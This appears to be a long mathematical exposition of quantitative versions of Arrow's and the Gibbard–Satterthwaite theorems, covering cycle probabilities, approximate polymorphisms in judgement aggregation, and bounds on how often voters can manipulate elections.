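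With many voters, the Borda count is far from every rule on the list, so it must violate IIA, in this sense, at a rate that stays above a positive bound as the electorate grows. The same reasoning covers a rule that slightly violates both requirements, because G cycles at most as often as F does plus the share of profiles where they differ. Relaxing one requirement instead of the other doesn't avoid the impossibility, although the minimum violation rate may differ.

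### Keller's bound and a rule that nearly reaches it

Kalai's bound for balanced rules is linear, so a rule ten times closer to a dictatorship may cycle a tenth as often. Keller showed that no linear bound holds for rules that may favour some options. Mossel conjectured that some fixed power of ε would be enough, and Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, proved that the power is 3. For three options, the bounds compare as follows, with a different constant C in each row:

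| Result | Rules covered | Minimum cycle probability at distance ε |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai | IIA and balanced | Cε |
| Mossel | IIA | exp(−C/ε^21) |
| Keller | IIA | Cε³ |

For k options, Keller's bound is C(ε/k²)³.

The cube is necessary because of rules like the following, which always puts a above c. It also puts a above b unless a large enough majority prefers b, and b above c unless a large enough majority prefers c. The quotas are set so that each of these two exceptions has probability ε. Removing either exception would put the rule on the list, so it is at distance at most ε from a rule that never cycles. It cycles only when both exceptions occur, which puts b over a, c over b and a over c.

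The two majorities are negatively correlated, because c b a is the only one of the six rankings that supports both. The probability of both upsets is therefore much smaller than the ε² it would be if they were independent. Keller shows that it is ε³ up to a logarithmic factor, and reverse hypercontractivity guarantees that it is at least ε³.

For example, with 10,000 voters and a quota of 5,083 votes, each upset occurs with probability about 5%. If two upsets were independent, they would coincide at 0.25% of profiles. The normal approximation gives an actual figure of about 0.035%, compared with the guaranteed minimum of 0.0125%. The rule is responsive in one sense, since a 50.8% majority is enough to overturn a default. It counts as nearly fixed only because majorities that large are uncommon when 10,000 people vote at random.

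An extreme version of this rule requires a unanimous vote for either upset. It cycles only at the profile where every voter submits c b a, so its cycle probability is 6^(−n). The minimum implied by the exact theorem is therefore attainable, but only by a rule that violates unanimity at that profile.

The cube also depends on allowing a rule to fix one pair completely. Keller's second theorem covers rules in which every pair is at least ε away from being fixed or following one voter. For these rules, the cycle probability is at least a constant times a power of ε whose exponent approaches 9/8 as ε shrinks, so the bound is nearly linear. Keller conjectures that no rule under Arrow's conditions cycles less often than the one whose cycle probability is at most 0.471^n. The second theorem gives a lower bound of C·0.458^n, which leaves little room to improve the rate of decline.

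### What the constants are worth in practice

For neutral rules, the bounds are good enough to use. If such a rule produces no cycles on 1,000 random profiles, the cycle probability is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. By the estimate above, the verdict on each pair then matches one voter's preference, or its reverse, except about 0.7% of the time. The lower bound is also easy to apply, because W1 depends only on how often each voter is on the winning side. In a nine-member committee that decides by majority, each member's vote matches the verdict 63.7% of the time. This makes W1 about 0.67, so at least 7.3% of profiles produce a cycle.

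The general theorems give no such figures. Keller's proof gets C by putting ε = 2^(−500,003) into Mossel's bound. If Mossel's constant is of ordinary size, C written as a decimal starts with so many zeros that the count of zeros is itself a number with about three million digits. Keller calls the constant "clearly non-optimal" and lists improving it as an open problem. Until somebody does, the Cε³ bound describes how the minimum changes with distance but gives no practical minimum for a particular rule.

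Mossel also proves a version with constants of ordinary size, whose bound depends on the number of voters n. With three options and ε below 1/324, a rule that cycles with probability under ε³/(36n³) is within 10ε of the list. For ε = 0.003 and n = 100, a rule more than 3% away from the list must therefore cycle on at least about one profile in 10^15. For ten voters and the same ε, the bound is weaker than the 6^(−10) that follows from Arrow's theorem alone.

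These numbers are tiny because of the methods of proof, and they don't estimate how often real rules cycle. Majority cycles at 8.8% of profiles in the limit, and even the quota rule, which was designed to cycle rarely, cycles at one in 2,800. Anyone with a particular rule in mind can estimate its cycle probability by simulation, preferably with a more realistic population than impartial culture, since correlated voters may produce far fewer cycles. The general theorem is more useful to someone still looking for a rule, because it shows that under impartial culture the cycle probability of IIA rules can't go to zero as the electorate grows unless the rules also approach Mossel's list.

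## Why almost consistent rules lie close to fully consistent ones

Under IIA, a rule for three options decides three yes-or-no questions by separate votes, and the answers must form a ranking. Many group decisions that don't involve rankings also settle yes-or-no questions by separate votes and need the answers to be consistent. Here too, a rule that is almost always consistent is close to one that is always consistent, but the always-consistent rules need not be dictatorships.

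### Questions with linked answers

Nehama describes a committee deciding whether to deploy a network protocol. The members all agree to deploy it exactly when it is both secure and scalable. A third of them think it is both, a third think it is only secure, and a third think it is only scalable. If the committee takes a majority vote on each question, two thirds accept that the protocol is secure and two thirds that it is scalable, but two thirds vote against deploying it. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in 1986 for courts with several judges, and later writers named it the doctrinal paradox. A content policy has the same structure if moderators remove a post when it is both false and harmful.

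A predicate is the set of combinations of answers that count as consistent. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the predicate for the questions "a", "b" and "a-and-b" is {000, 010, 100, 111}. For rankings, the questions are whether a beats b, whether b beats c and whether c beats a. The predicate then contains every triple except 000 and 111.

A rule satisfies independence if it answers each question by applying some function to the votes on that question alone. For rankings, this condition is called IIA. The functions form a polymorphism of the predicate if the collective answers are consistent whenever every voter's answers are. They form an approximate polymorphism if the collective answers are consistent with high probability when voters draw their answers independently from some distribution on the predicate. *Generalized polymorphisms* (Chase and Filmus, 2023) traces the term "polymorphism"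 to universal algebra.

Majority voting is often inconsistent when the conclusion is a-and-b. With three voters and four equally likely opinions, it is inconsistent at 6 of the 64 profiles, or 9.4%. The rate approaches 25% in a large committee, because the majority accepts both premises about a quarter of the time but almost always rejects the conclusion, which only about a quarter of the members accept.

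The polymorphisms of this predicate include the oligarchies described earlier, which return yes only when every member of some fixed group votes yes. The others always return no for the conclusion and one premise, and can use any rule for the other premise.

### The linearity test

The earliest theorem about approximate polymorphisms comes from computer science. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a quick way to check whether a program computes a linear function. Here, a linear function is the parity of some fixed set of input bits: it returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Such a function satisfies f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y), where addition is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. The test picks x and y at random and checks this equation. It needs only three values of f, which is the minimum, according to *Linearity Testing* (Moshkovitz, 2016). In voting terms, x and y are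 the votes on a and b, and x + y gives the votes on a third question, "a-xor-b", which is whether exactly one of a and b is true.

> If f passes the test with probability at least 1 − ε, then f differs from some parity function on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

This holds for any number of input bits. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, later gave a proof that uses the Fourier coefficients from the previous section. If we write votes as +1 and −1, the parity of a set S becomes the product of the votes in S, and f passes exactly when f(x)f(y)f(xy) = 1, where xy multiplies the two lists vote by vote. When we expand all three factors and take the average, only the terms that use the same set S three times survive. Therefore

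P(pass) = 1/2 + (1/2) · Σ f̂(S)³.

The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most the largest coefficient. If f passes with probability at least 1 − ε, some coefficient f̂(S) is at least 1 − 2ε. This coefficient is the probability that f agrees with the parity of S minus the probability that it disagrees, so f disagrees with that parity with probability at most ε.

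### Almost consistent rules for a-and-b

This proof relies on the fact that adding y to x twice gives back x. "And" cannot be undone this way, so Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) take another approach in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* for rules that use one function f on all three questions. They fix the votes x on a and average over the votes y on b. If f is nearly always consistent, the average of f(x-and-y) must be close to λf(x) for most x, where λ is the probability that f answers yes to b. An oligarchy of k members satisfies this equation exactly, with λ = 2^(−k).

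"AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation" shows that if a voting rule f satisfies f(x ∧ y) = f(x) ∧ f(y) for all but a small fraction δ of vote pairs x and y, then f is close to a constant or an oligarchy (the AND of some subset of the votes). How small δ must be for a given degree of closeness does not depend on the number of voters n. Nehama's earlier bound on the distance was proportional to (nδ)^(1/3), so it gave no information unless δ was well below 1/n.

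For rules that fail fairly often, there is also a partial result. *Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) showed that a function consistent more than about 81.5% of the time must correlate with the parity of some small group of voters. (The empty group counts, and correlating with it means leaning towards yes or no.) Filmus and colleagues had conjectured a threshold of 75%, the limit for majority voting, but the paper showed that this is too low.

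Tolerating errors in only one direction allows more rules. If three fixed members decide every question by majority, the conclusion never passes unless both premises do, and when both premises pass, the conclusion passes 62.5% of the time. This rule is far from every oligarchy, but Filmus and colleagues prove that such one-sided rules are close to rules that a bounded number of voters control.

### The theorem for every yes-or-no predicate

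Nehama left open whether some predicate allows almost consistent rules that resemble no consistent one. Alekseev and Filmus proved that no predicate on yes-or-no questions does:

For any non-empty predicate on yes-or-no questions, any distribution that gives every consistent combination of answers a positive probability, and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 that works for any number of voters. If a rule decides each question separately and is inconsistent with probability at most δ, then some polymorphism of the predicate differs from it on each question with probability at most ε.

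The polymorphism may use a different function for each question. Mossel's theorem is the special case for rankings.

The proof resembles that of the triangle removal lemma in graph theory, which states that if very few triples of points in a network form triangles, deleting a small share of the edges can destroy every triangle. To prove the lemma, one divides the points into a bounded number of groups so that the edges between most pairs of groups look random. One then deletes the edges inside groups, between groups whose connections don't look random, and between groups with few connections. If a triangle survived, its three groups would have many random-looking connections between them and so contain many triangles, contrary to the assumption.

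In the simplest voting example, at most one of two proposals may pass, so the predicate is {00, 01, 10}. Alekseev and Filmus find a bounded set of voters such that, once we fix their votes, usually no other voter has much influence. When fixing these votes leaves an influential voter or means that a proposal almost never passes, they change the rule so that the proposal always fails, which alters few outcomes overall.

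Suppose the changed rule could still pass both proposals. Then some way of fixing the chosen votes gives each proposal a real chance of passing and leaves no other voter influential. The "It Ain't Over Till It's Over" theorem implies that the outcome of such a vote usually remains open even when nearly all the votes are in. We can therefore leave a few voters undecided on one proposal and a few different voters undecided on the other. Each proposal can still pass, and the two outcomes are independent, so both pass with at least some minimum probability. The original rule would then be inconsistent more often than we assumed.

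Other predicates need more care, because answering no is not always safe. The argument also fails for a-xor-b, because the parity of all the votes is undecided until the last vote, yet using it on all three questions never produces an inconsistency. For questions linked by parity, Alekseev and Filmus first prove a version of the linearity test that works for any distribution with full support, then apply the argument about undecided voters to the remaining questions.

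The δ from this proof is tiny, because 1/δ grows like a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height increases as ε shrinks. Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that δ could be a fixed power of ε or even proportional to it, as it is for parity. But δ can't be proportional to ε for every predicate, because Keller's quota rule is at distance about ε from the rules that never cycle, yet it cycles with probability only about ε³.

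The theorem has not yet been proved in general for questions with more than two possible answers. Alekseev and Filmus prove it when every question is flexible, meaning that some consistent combination of answers stays consistent whatever the answer to that question is changed to. The simplest case they can't handle has three questions with possible answers 0, 1 and 2, where the sum of the answers must not be divisible by 3.

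### Requiring the same function on every question

The earlier example of a committee with two special members shows why the theorem allows different functions. Its third question is whether a and b are *not* both true (NAND). The committee uses a single function f. If at most 60% of the committee votes yes, f requires a yes from both special members; otherwise, it requires a yes from at least one of them.

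The collective answers to a and b are both yes exactly when both special members vote yes on both questions. The third answer should therefore be no in that case and yes in every other. Both special members then vote no on the third question, and otherwise at least one votes yes, so requiring a yes from at least one of them gives the correct answer.

An inconsistency can occur only if the share of yes votes on some question falls on the opposite side of 60% from its expected value, which is 50% for a and b and 75% for the third question. The probability of an inconsistency is below 4% with 100 members and below one in a billion with 1,000. But on a and b, f differs from each special member's vote about a quarter of the time, and from anyone else's about half the time. The only exact solutions that use the same function for every question are dictatorships, so f is not close to any such solution.

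In effect, f combines two functions, and the committee almost never uses both on the same question. Chase and colleagues call such a pair a skew polymorphism. If each question can have its own function, the committee can require support from both special members on a and b, and from one of them on the third question. That rule is always consistent, and f is close to it. If we reword the third question as "are a and b both true?", the rule becomes an oligarchy of two. The committee is therefore almost an oligarchy, which was excluded from the list of exact solutions because they had to use the same function on every question.

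This problem occurs with only two logical connectives, NAND and NOR ("neither is true"). Suppose a connective determines the last answer from the others, all combinations of the other answers are equally likely, and the rule must apply the same function to every question. Chase and colleagues show that, for any other connective, an almost consistent rule is then close to either an exact polymorphism, a constant, one voter's answer, or the reverse of that answer.

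### Sorting objects into categories

Filmus used the general theorem for part of his result on sorting objects into categories without leaving any empty. The first step is to find all the rules that never leave a category empty. Some copy a single voter's classification, possibly with the categories relabelled. Others permanently assign at least one object to each category. With four objects and three categories, for instance, a rule could fix one object in each category and let the voters decide only about the fourth. A rule that is far from constant on every object can't be close to the second kind, so if it seldom leaves a category empty, it must be close to a rule that copies one voter.

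The general theorem applies when there are more objects than categories, because every question is then flexible: the other objects can fill all the categories. When the numbers are equal, moving any object leaves its category empty, so Filmus needs a different argument. Suppose there are n ≥ 3 of each, voters choose uniformly among the allowed classifications, and the rule never fails. Let pᵢ be the probability that object i ends up in a particular category. These probabilities add up to 1, because each category receives exactly one object. Every voter puts objects i and j in different categories, and the rule must never put both in this one. Filmus shows that this requires

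(n − 1)² pᵢpⱼ ≤ (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ).

Adding these inequalities over all j other than i shows that pᵢ is either 1 or at most 1/n. The category therefore either has a permanent object or receives each object with probability exactly 1/n, which happens only if a single voter decides. A version of this argument that allows rare failures gives a δ proportional to ε⁴, which is much better than the tower bound.

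### Relaxing independence instead

The committee in the network example could avoid inconsistency by voting only on security and scalability and deriving the deployment decision from the results. This premise-based procedure violates independence, because the same votes on deployment can lead to different decisions. With three members and equally likely opinions, the probability of a violation on the deployment question is 7/48, or 14.6%, under Nehama's redrawing test. Majority voting on every question was inconsistent only 9.4% of the time.

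A rule that only rarely violates independence or consistency must also be close to a polymorphism. Nisan's argument from the previous section isn't specific to rankings, and it converts such a rule into a nearby one that is always independent and seldom inconsistent. The theorem of Alekseev and Filmus then applies to the new rule. Nehama uses a similar conversion for other predicates. For a, b and a-xor-b, Nehama shows that a rule within 0.1% of an independent rule and within 0.1% of a consistent one is within 2.7% of a rule that is both.

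Falik and Friedgut reach a similar conclusion directly for their variant of IIA. If a rule over m options has a total violation rate of ε, their bound on its distance to a constant rule or a rearranged dictatorship is proportional to m⁸ε. The result extends, with a different polynomial in m, to rules that choose a single winner, or a president and two vice-presidents.

People disagree about whether to keep independence. Nehama argues that a member's change of mind on one issue often shouldn't alter the group's answer on another. He also cites a proof by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that any rule without independence lets some member change the group's answer on an issue in their favour by misreporting their views. Critics such as Bruce Chapman and Philippe Mongin object that independence makes the group ignore its members' reasons. Anyone persuaded by them should be willing to violate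 independence often, as the premise-based procedure does, because the only rules gained by allowing rare violations are slightly altered polymorphisms.

### When closeness is bad news

For some predicates, being close to a polymorphism is not a serious restriction. For example, suppose again that at most one of two proposals may pass. With an odd number of voters, majority voting never passes both, because any two majorities share a voter, who would have had to vote for both proposals, which is not allowed. The theorem of Alekseev and Filmus therefore yields an impossibility result only when every polymorphism is degenerate.

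| Linked questions | Rules that are never inconsistent |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons of three options | One voter's ranking or its reverse; rules that fix at least two of the three comparisons so that no cycle can occur |
| a, b, a-and-b | Oligarchies; rules that always reject the conclusion and one premise |
| a, b, a-xor-b | The parity of a group's votes, possibly reversed on two of the questions; constant rules with consistent answers |
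| Two proposals, at most one may pass | Majority voting with an odd number of voters, and many others |

A rule can be useless without having a dictator, as parity functions show. With an odd number of voters, the parity of all the votes satisfies unanimity, treats all voters alike and is never inconsistent on a-xor-b. But a voter who switches from no to yes can change the group's answer from yes to no, and with three or more voters the result matches a given voter's opinion only half the time. For a programmer using the linearity test, however, closeness to a parity function is desirable because it means the program is nearly correct.

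Oligarchies are harder to judge. When members independently vote yes or no on a premise with equal probability, an oligarchy of k members accepts it with probability 2^(−k). If the rule has to accept each premise at least 5% of the time, the oligarchy can have at most four members, however large the committee is. Power therefore can't be shared widely, but an oligarchy may still suit a group that wants two or three people to hold vetoes.

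For yes-or-no questions, a finite check can determine whether a predicate has a polymorphism that satisfies unanimity without being a dictatorship. Filmus reports a theorem of Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman, refined by Mario Szegedy and Yixin Xu, that limits what must be checked. If such a polymorphism exists, at least one of the following is an example: the parity of three voters on every question, the majority of three voters on every question, or a rule for two voters that requires both to say yes on some questions and at least one to say yes on the others.

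Without unanimity, the question is whether every polymorphism is degenerate, meaning that it either follows a single voter or fixes enough answers to guarantee consistency. *Triviality of promise polymorphisms* (2026) extends an earlier result showing that it is enough to check the rules for two voters. With three yes-or-no questions, there are 4,096 such rules. When the third answer must be the conjunction of the first two, the search soon finds the oligarchy of both voters, which answers yes only if both do. For rankings of three options, it finds only degenerate rules.

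## The quantitative Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem give a lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles for any voting rule that is far from every strategyproof rule. The first version relies on the quantitative Arrow theorem. Its motivation came from computer science, where researchers had hoped to protect elections by making successful manipulations too hard to find.

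### Computational hardness as a barrier

To manipulate an election, a voter must find a false ranking that gets them a better result than their true one. *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proposed using a voting rule under which this search takes too long, even for a voter who knows everyone else's ballot.

Under many common rules, the search is easy. The voter puts the option they want to elect first, then fills each lower place with any option that can go there without beating it. If no option fits, no ballot will work. Suppose the other voters' Borda scores are 6 for a, 5 for b and 4 for c. A voter who honestly submits b a c ties a and b at 7, and a wins the tie alphabetically. The procedure puts b first again, but puts c second because a would win from there, so b wins by 7 to 6. The same method works for plurality and for Copeland's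 rule, which scores each option by its head-to-head majority wins minus its losses.

The method fails for a variant of Copeland's rule that chess federations use, which breaks ties by adding up the Copeland scores of the opponents each option has beaten. Moving an option up a ballot can then help its rivals indirectly. Bartholdi and his co-authors proved that deciding whether a voter can make a given option win under this rule is NP-complete. It is therefore as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and no known algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time.

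Their proof turns the problem of finding true and false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "x or y or not-z", into a chess tournament. Each clause becomes a player who has already beaten the three players representing its terms. The remaining games are each between a variable and its negation, and a term counts as true if its player loses. A clause's player catches up with the favourite only if all three of its terms win, so the favourite wins outright exactly when every clause contains a true term. In the voting version, the other voters are tied on the undecided contests, and the manipulator's ballot settles them.

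Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010) reviewed two decades of work on this idea in *AI's War on Manipulation*. They describe the reliance on NP-hardness as its most controversial part, because an NP-hard problem can have some difficult cases and still be easy in the cases that arise in practice. For instance, deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, but a computer does it quickly when the numbers are small. Hardness for a single voter also requires many options. With three options the voter has only six rankings to try, and even with ten, a computer can check all 3.6 million or so one by one.

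A barrier to manipulation can work in typical elections only if manipulations are hard to find in most manipulable profiles, or if manipulable profiles are very rare. The quantitative theorems address the second possibility.

### Manipulation power

Friedgut and colleagues measure manipulation using random changes to ballots, not strategic ones. They draw a profile uniformly at random, then replace voter i's ballot with another random ranking. The manipulation power of voter i is the probability that voter i, judging by their original ranking, prefers the new winner to the original one. The total manipulation power of the rule is the sum over all voters.

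Under plurality voting with three voters, three options and alphabetical tie-breaking, a voter can gain by misreporting only if all three first choices differ. This happens with probability 2/9, and *a* then wins. The voter who put *b* first can gain by switching to *c* if their ranking is *b c a*, and the voter who put *c* first can gain by switching to *b* if theirs is *c b a*. Each has the required ranking with probability 1/2, so at least one of them can manipulate with probability 3/4. This makes 36 of the 216 profiles manipulable, or one in six. When the first choices all differ, one voter can gain on average, and a random ranking has the first choice that voter needs with probability 1/3. The total manipulation power is therefore 2/9 × 1/3 = 2/27, or about 7.4%.

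A voter's manipulation power measures how often that voter's lies succeed, whatever the size of the gain. The sum of all voters' powers is at most the average number of voters who can manipulate. If the sum is at least t, then at least one of the n voters has power t/n or more, so at least a fraction t/n of profiles is manipulable.

### Three options

Friedgut and his co-authors proved the first general theorem under impartial culture:

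Suppose a rule for three options is ε-far from every dictatorship and elects each option with probability at least ε. Then its total manipulation power is at least Cε⁶, for any number of voters. If the rule is also neutral, the total is at least C′ε².

C and C′ are positive constants. The proof has three steps.

The first step shows that if voters rarely gain by lying, then the choice between a and b hardly depends on where voters place c. Fix how every voter ranks a against b. Each voter can still put c above both, between them or below both, which leaves 3^n profiles. Suppose a wins at one of these profiles and b at another. From each of the two, move c to the bottom of every ballot, one voter at a time. Both sequences end at the same profile, so the winner must change along at least one of them.

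Suppose a voter lowers c and the winner changes from a to another option t. If the voter's original ranking has t above a, then a voter who truly holds that ranking gains by submitting the new one. If the original ranking has a above t, so does the new one, because lowering c can't move t above a. A voter who truly holds the new ranking then gains by submitting the original. Either way, one of the two profiles is manipulable.

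Friedgut and colleagues count such changes using Harris's inequality. It implies that if lowering c never takes a profile out of either of two sets, the sets overlap at least as much as independent sets of the same size would. The profiles where a wins and those where b wins don't overlap, so lowering c must often take a profile out of one of these sets. For two random profiles with the same votes on a against b, the probability that a wins at the first and b at the second is at most six times the total manipulation power.

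The second step, much like Nisan's argument, turns the rule F into a pairwise rule G that satisfies IIA. G ranks a above b if, among all profiles with the same votes on that pair, F elects a more often than b. When F elects a, G usually ranks a above both other options, and then there is no cycle. This can fail only if, for some pair, F elects the option that wins less often given the votes on that pair. If this happens with probability p for a given pair, then with probability at least p², F elects different options from that pair on two random profiles with the same votes on it. By the first step, p is therefore at most √(6m), where m is the total manipulation power. There are three pairs, so G cycles with probability at most 3√(6m).

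The last step applies the quantitative Arrow theorem to G, which is almost as far from the rules that never cycle as F is from dictatorships and from rules with only two possible winners. By Keller's theorem, G cycles with probability at least a constant times ε³. The second step bounds this probability above by a constant times √m, so m is at least a constant times ε⁶. For neutral rules, Kalai's lower bound on the probability of a cycle is linear in ε, so m is at least a constant times ε².

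C is proportional to the square of Keller's constant, which was already far too small to use. C′ has a reasonable size.

No lower bound on total manipulation power can grow with n. If a rule applies plurality to the votes of three fixed voters and ignores everyone else, the total stays at 2/27 however many other voters there are.

### Four or more options

The first step of this proof did not extend to more options. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, whose result dates from 2009, used a different method for neutral rules with k ≥ 4 options. If such a rule is ε-far from every rule that depends on one voter, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

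ε²/(10⁴ n³ k³⁰).

Profiles form a graph in which two profiles are connected if they differ in one voter's ballot. A voting rule divides this graph into k regions, one for each possible winner, and every manipulable profile lies on a border between regions. But a profile on a border need not be manipulable, because the winner can also change when a voter honestly changes their mind. Manipulation is unavoidable where three regions come close together.

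To find such places, Isaksson and colleagues show that one voter can often switch the winner between a and b, and that a different voter can often switch it between c and d. Neutrality lets them choose four different options. They then draw a path from every switch between a and b to every switch between c and d. No voter changes their order of a and b along the first part of the path, and no voter changes their order of c and d along the rest.

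Each path must leave the first border at some point. If the winner changes between a and b there, even though no voter has reordered them, some voter can manipulate. Otherwise a third candidate wins, and changing two voters' ballots is enough to make each of the three win. Applying the exact Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to those two voters, with everyone else's ballots fixed, gives a manipulable profile nearby.

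There are many paths, and each manipulable profile can account for only a limited number of them, so there must be many manipulable profiles. The n³ arises because each border has size proportional to ε/n and the paths have about 2n steps.

Neutrality is a stronger assumption than it looks. At Condorcet's profile, renaming a as b, b as c and c as a only changes which voter casts which ballot. A rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike would therefore have to elect an option that the renaming leaves unchanged, but the renaming changes all three. Mossel and Rácz also give examples where neutrality fails, including a search engine in child-safe mode, which must never rank an adult page first, and a 2010 New York State Senate election in which a dead man on the ballot received 828 votes.

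They proved a theorem for every rule with k ≥ 3 options. If a rule is ε-far from every strategyproof rule, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

Without neutrality, the two borders may share an option. For example, voter 1's border may be between a and b, and voter 2's between a and c. At a profile on both borders, these voters can produce three different winners between them, so a manipulable profile is again nearby. To show that the borders overlap, Mossel and Rácz group profiles by the votes on the relevant pair. In some groups, nearly every profile lies on the border. If such groups are common for both pairs, the reverse hypercontractive inequality, which also appears in the proof of Mossel's Arrow theorem, guarantees enough overlap. In the remaining groups, many profiles lie at the edge of the border, and most of these are close to a manipulable profile.

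The exceptions are profiles at which voter 1, given everyone else's ballots, picks the winner from three or more options. Because the rule is far from a dictatorship, voter 1 cannot have this power at every profile, and manipulable profiles occur where it ends.

Much of the work concerns rules with a single voter, which can also be manipulable. For example, if a rule always elects the voter's second choice, the voter can get their favorite elected by swapping their top two. For such rules, the share of manipulable profiles is at least ε³/(10⁵k¹⁶).

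### A minimum of 10^(−267)

For 100 voters, three options and a rule at distance ε = 0.1 from every strategyproof rule, the general bound guarantees that the share of manipulable profiles is at least about 10^(−267). This is the product of 10^(−15) from ε¹⁵, 10^(−39) from the constant, 10^(−134) from dividing by n⁶⁷, and about 10^(−79) from dividing by 3¹⁶⁶.

With 100 voters, the exact theorem alone gives a stronger bound than the general one, because it guarantees at least one manipulable profile out of 6¹⁰⁰, a share of about 10^(−78). For this ε and three options, the general bound becomes the stronger one only at about 400 voters. With 1,000 voters, the general bound is about 10^(−334), while the exact theorem gives about 10^(−778).

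Mossel and Rácz didn't try to optimise their bound and don't believe that their techniques can give a tight one. Both papers also contain simpler bounds with k! in them, which are much better when there are few options:

| Result | Rules covered | Minimum share of manipulable profiles | ε = 0.1, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaksson and colleagues | Neutral, k ≥ 4 | ε²/(10⁴n³k³⁰) | 9 × 10^(−31) for k = 4 |
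| Isaksson and colleagues, simpler version | Neutral, k ≥ 4 | ε²/(2n³k⁶(k!)²) | 2 × 10^(−15) for k = 4 |
| Mossel and Rácz | All, k ≥ 3 | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷k¹⁶⁶) | 10^(−267) for k = 3 |
| Mossel and Rácz, simpler version | All, k ≥ 3 | ε⁵/(4n⁷k¹²(k!)⁴) | 4 × 10^(−29) for k = 3 |

In the last bound, ε is the distance from a larger family, which contains every rule that depends on one voter or has at most two possible winners.

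These theorems still establish that manipulation is "non-negligible" in the sense used in complexity theory, where a probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than every fixed power of 1/n. The convention is used because an event whose probability is at least a fixed power of 1/n will probably occur within a number of attempts polynomial in n. By this standard n^(−67) is non-negligible and 2^(−n) is negligible, although n^(−67) is smaller for every electorate of between 2 and about 600 voters.

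People who run elections use the word "negligible" differently. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) quotes the economist Prasanta Pattanaik, who wrote soon after the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem that "one need not be unduly worried" about strategic voting if it is unlikely enough. A chance of 10^(−267) is negligible in that sense, but it is only a lower bound, so it is not evidence that manipulation is rare.

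### How often one voter can manipulate

Under plurality with three options, a voter can gain only if the top two options are almost tied and the voter's favourite is in third place. Under impartial culture, the gap between two options' totals has a standard deviation of √(2n/3), so the probability of any particular small gap is proportional to 1/√n. Summed over the possible pairs, about 1.5/√n of profiles are manipulable in large electorates. This is about 15% with 100 voters, 1.5% with 10,000 and 0.15% with a million.

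For 100 voters, the true figure is thus more than 10^265 times the general bound.

When a near-tie occurs, many voters can exploit it, because about half of the third option's supporters, or a sixth of the electorate, prefer the runner-up to the winner. In an electorate of 10,000, a given voter can therefore manipulate about 0.24% of the time, and on average about 24 voters can do so. That average grows like √n, even as manipulable profiles become rarer. Mossel and Rácz ask whether rules that treat all voters alike can keep it lower.

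Xia proved that the rate is of order 1/√n for many other rules, including Borda, Copeland and the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Before this, the best lower bound for several of these rules was n^(−67). The theorem covers impartial culture and many other distributions. More extreme manipulations are rarer. With three options and a scoring rule such as Borda, a small coalition that wants the last-placed option to win can make it win at only about 1/n of profiles.

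It is still unclear how low the manipulation power of the most powerful voter can be under an arbitrary rule. For three options and fixed ε, the theorem of Friedgut and colleagues implies a lower bound of order 1/n, and they left open whether this bound can be improved. Plurality achieves 1/√n.

### Coalitions of about √n voters

A group that coordinates its ballots can overcome a larger gap than a single voter can. With 10,000 voters and three options, the standard deviation of the gap between two options under plurality is about 82 votes, so a group of ten can seldom change the result, but a group of a thousand almost always can.

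Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed that the threshold coalition size for scoring rules is √n, where n is the number of voters. Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended this to nearly all common rules. As n grows, a coalition much smaller than √n can almost never change the winner, and one much larger can almost always elect any option it likes.

Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2018), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, studied coalitions of c√n voters in an electorate of n. They assume that voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, that every ranking has positive probability, and that each option's probability of winning stays bounded away from zero as n grows. Under common voting rules, the limiting probability that such a coalition can change the winner rises smoothly with c and is strictly between 0 and 1.

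The upper end of the transition doesn't depend on the details of the rule, as long as the rule treats all voters alike. If an option wins at a substantial share of profiles, nearly every profile can be turned into one where it wins by changing at most a few multiples of √n ballots. A large enough coalition contains enough voters with each ranking to make these changes itself. The guarantee is again much weaker than what happens in practice. Under impartial culture with three equally successful options, the paper's formula guarantees a 90% chance of success only if the coalition has about 386√n members, which is more than the whole electorate unless there are at least about 150,000 voters.

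Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, measured the transition for the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one option and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. With three options and votes of varying weight, a coalition of m voters who joined n others could elect its chosen option with probability close to

1 − (2/3)e^(−m/√n).

This is 33% without a coalition, 75% when m equals √n and 97% when m is three times √n.

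Walsh's program solved every case near the threshold with very little searching, even though manipulating this rule with weighted votes is NP-hard and many other NP-hard problems are difficult to solve near their thresholds. To produce hard cases, Walsh had to construct a deadlock in which all the other voters veto the coalition's favourite and the coalition has exactly twice their total weight. The coalition then has to split the weight of its vetoes exactly evenly between the other two options. Adding a single random vote of similar weight made the problem easy again.

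### What remains of the hardness barrier

Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". In their theorem and Mossel and Rácz's, the lies can be very simple. A program picks a random profile, a random voter and four adjacent options on that voter's ballot, and shuffles them. If the rule is far from strategyproof, the shuffle is a manipulation with probability at least a fixed power of 1/n and 1/k. The program only needs to be able to compute the winner, and it finds a manipulation in a polynomial number of attempts on average.

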